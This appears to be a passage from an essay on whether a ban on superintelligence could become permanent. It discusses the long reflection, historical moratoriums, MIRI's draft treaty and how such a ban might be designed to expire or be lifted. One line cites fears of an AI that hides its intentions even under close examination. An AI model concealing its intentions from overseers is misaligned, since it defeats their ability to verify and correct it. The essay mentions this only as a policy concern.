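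MacAskill favors the middle phase because he thinks we are probably making terrible moral mistakes. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he points out that Aristotle was brilliant and deeply committed to ethics, yet defended slavery. A civilization that settled the stars today might spread errors as bad as that one. MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and in another interview he suggests perhaps a million years. For a species that may last billions of years, he says, this is like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

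During the long reflection, people would put off anything irreversible, such as settling space or telling an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it, but they would not have to ban AI. MacAskill expects people to have far more intelligence and technology by then, and AI systems might supply arguments while humans made the decisions. *The Long (Self-)Correction* comes closer to a case for a long ban. It argues that humans are too flawed to build powerful AI yet, partly because we are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realize it. Correcting those flaws could take a very long time, and if it never succeeded, a ban that depended on it would never end.

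The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, called the proposal "spectacularly bad". It would be hard to carry out, because ordinary changes in language, religion and family life can be irreversible too, and a world government would need enormous power to prevent them all. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the dispute to a difference in values. Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present standards, so he has less reason to want people to stop and plan it.

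People might also get worse at thinking during the wait. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, groups that misunderstand the world lose out in war, trade and economic growth. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because people are afraid to question them. If the economy also stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to compete for what there was. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave plenty of trade and growth, so this criticism applies mainly to the harsher ways of enforcing a ban. But under any such ban, no one could build superintelligence to test the belief that it was too dangerous.

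Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, argues that people who mainly want to prevent suffering gain less from keeping options open than they might expect. If careful, compassionate people end up in control, they will probably avoid most of the worst futures anyway. The greater danger is that such people lose control. The value of being able to lift a ban therefore depends on who will have that power.

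### How a temporary ban hardens

In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He expected governments to extend a temporary ban by default. His example is Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The moratorium became part of a broader plan to give up nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.

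Other moratoriums have ended quickly. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them the next year under new safety rules. The United States stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and started again in 2017. The halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 was broken by the Soviet Union in 1961, but it led to a 1963 treaty that still forbids tests in the atmosphere. The biologists wanted to go back to work and helped write the rules that let them. The nuclear powers could still test underground, so they had much less need to lift their ban.

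AI companies would want to resume development, which suggests that a short ban would end on time. After 50 years, though, those companies might no longer exist. Inspectors would depend on the ban for their careers, and so would workers whose jobs a superintelligence could do.

A temporary ban can outlast its original reason, as the ban on commercial whaling has. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and to reconsider the decision by 1990. Its scientists devised a way to set safe catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994 but never used. By then many member governments opposed whaling however many whales there were. The ban is still in force, but Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Japan left the commission in 2019. If a ban on superintelligence also outlasted its original reason, a frustrated country could walk out. Although whales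 can survive hunting by a few countries, a single country might be enough to build a superintelligence.

A ban can also keep people from meeting the conditions for lifting it. After 40 years, almost everyone who had trained a leading model would have retired. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a real AGI to study, with a burst of progress lasting weeks or months. A ban that stops development well before AGI confines them to weaker systems. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would stop development before AGI, because a system that could automate AI research might lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to intervene.

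The standard of safety may be impossible to meet. Matthew Barnett notes that many people fear an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that developers could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps centuries.

The ban could also become more frightening to lift the longer it lasted. By Barnett's figures, the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Thirty years at that rate would give developers 1,000 to 33,000 times as much computing power for the same money, and AI could improve very suddenly once they were free to use it. The MIRI draft would reduce this problem by stopping work on better AI chips.

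The officials who had to approve the end of the ban would have little reason to do so. People would blame them if advanced AI then caused a disaster, but if they refused, nobody could name the patients AI would have saved. Bostrom compares this kind of delay to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. He thinks competition would usually end the delay, but not if one international body had broad discretion over the timing.

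Nick Bostrom told UnHerd in 2023 that AI might become so stigmatized that the world entered a "permafrost" in which nobody ever developed superintelligence. He thought this was unlikely, but less unlikely than it had seemed a year earlier. By 2026 he was warning that a short moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". In his view, the risk depends on the kind of pause. If a leading developer slows down alone, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it comes from a political movement against AI. A worldwide prohibition is the most likely to become permanent because the work cannot continue anywhere, which is also what makes the prohibition effective.

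### Who decides that it is safe?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that MIRI published in May 2025, proposes a halt lasting "years, decades, or centuries". Humanity could lift it after reaching "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. When describing the long-term moratorium, Barnett and Scher don't say who would judge whether the confidence was justified, and they leave most decisions about that period for later.

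Barnett and Scher describe a gradual way out of the ban. Narrow AI for biology and medicine would stay legal, and the list of permitted activities would grow as people understood AI better. They also ask when it would be safe to let a closely monitored international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, develop AGI during the halt. Ending the ban in stages would avoid a single all-or-nothing vote and would give those deciding evidence from each stage before they allowed the next. Barnett and Scher rate their plan as having a low risk of war, misuse and loss of control, but a medium risk of locking in a bad future.

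MIRI's draft treaty, from six months later, is clearer about who would have power. The parties could change the compute thresholds after the treaty took effect. The United States and China would probably decide, since they would at first be the only members of its governing council. If both had to agree, and each had an independent 80% chance of accepting good evidence, they would lift the ban 64% of the time. With ten such members, that would fall to 11%. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would also require strong public support.

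A treaty may not record that its authors wanted it to end. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. A later generation with only the treaty's text could easily take it for a permanent ban.

### Designs that keep the choice open

An expiry date makes governments act to keep the ban. This matters most when they can't agree. Suppose that at each review they are equally likely to agree to continue the ban, agree to end it, or deadlock. A ban that expires unless governments renew it has a 4% chance of surviving three reviews, while one that continues unless they repeal it has a 30% chance. But with an expiry date, every country knows when to have its chips and engineers ready, and some might start early for fear that others would.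 An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that the ban will end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

Scheduled votes leave the ban in force during a deadlock, but each vote is another chance to approve a dangerous machine. If each vote had a 1% chance of approving one, voting every century instead of every ten years would cut the risk of at least one mistaken approval over 1,000 years from 63% to about 10%. However, with votes a century apart, people would wait an average of 50 years to approve a safe design that appeared at a random time, instead of five. At today's death rate, about 2.8 billion people would die during those extra 45 years, though superintelligence might not have saved them all.

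Protected safety research would keep experts in practice and produce the evidence that voters need. It would also bring together the people, computers and methods needed to break the ban. Studying only weak models would reduce this danger, but the results might not apply to a superintelligence.

Preserved records would let later generations understand what they were refusing, and change their minds without having to rediscover it. But a thief could use the records too, which is the same dilemma that the inspectors' knowledge raises. Governments could divide the records among eight countries so that any five could reconstruct them. Five careless or corrupt governments could then release them, and any four could withhold them forever. Requiring seven countries would make a leak less likely, but it would also let any two make the ban permanent.
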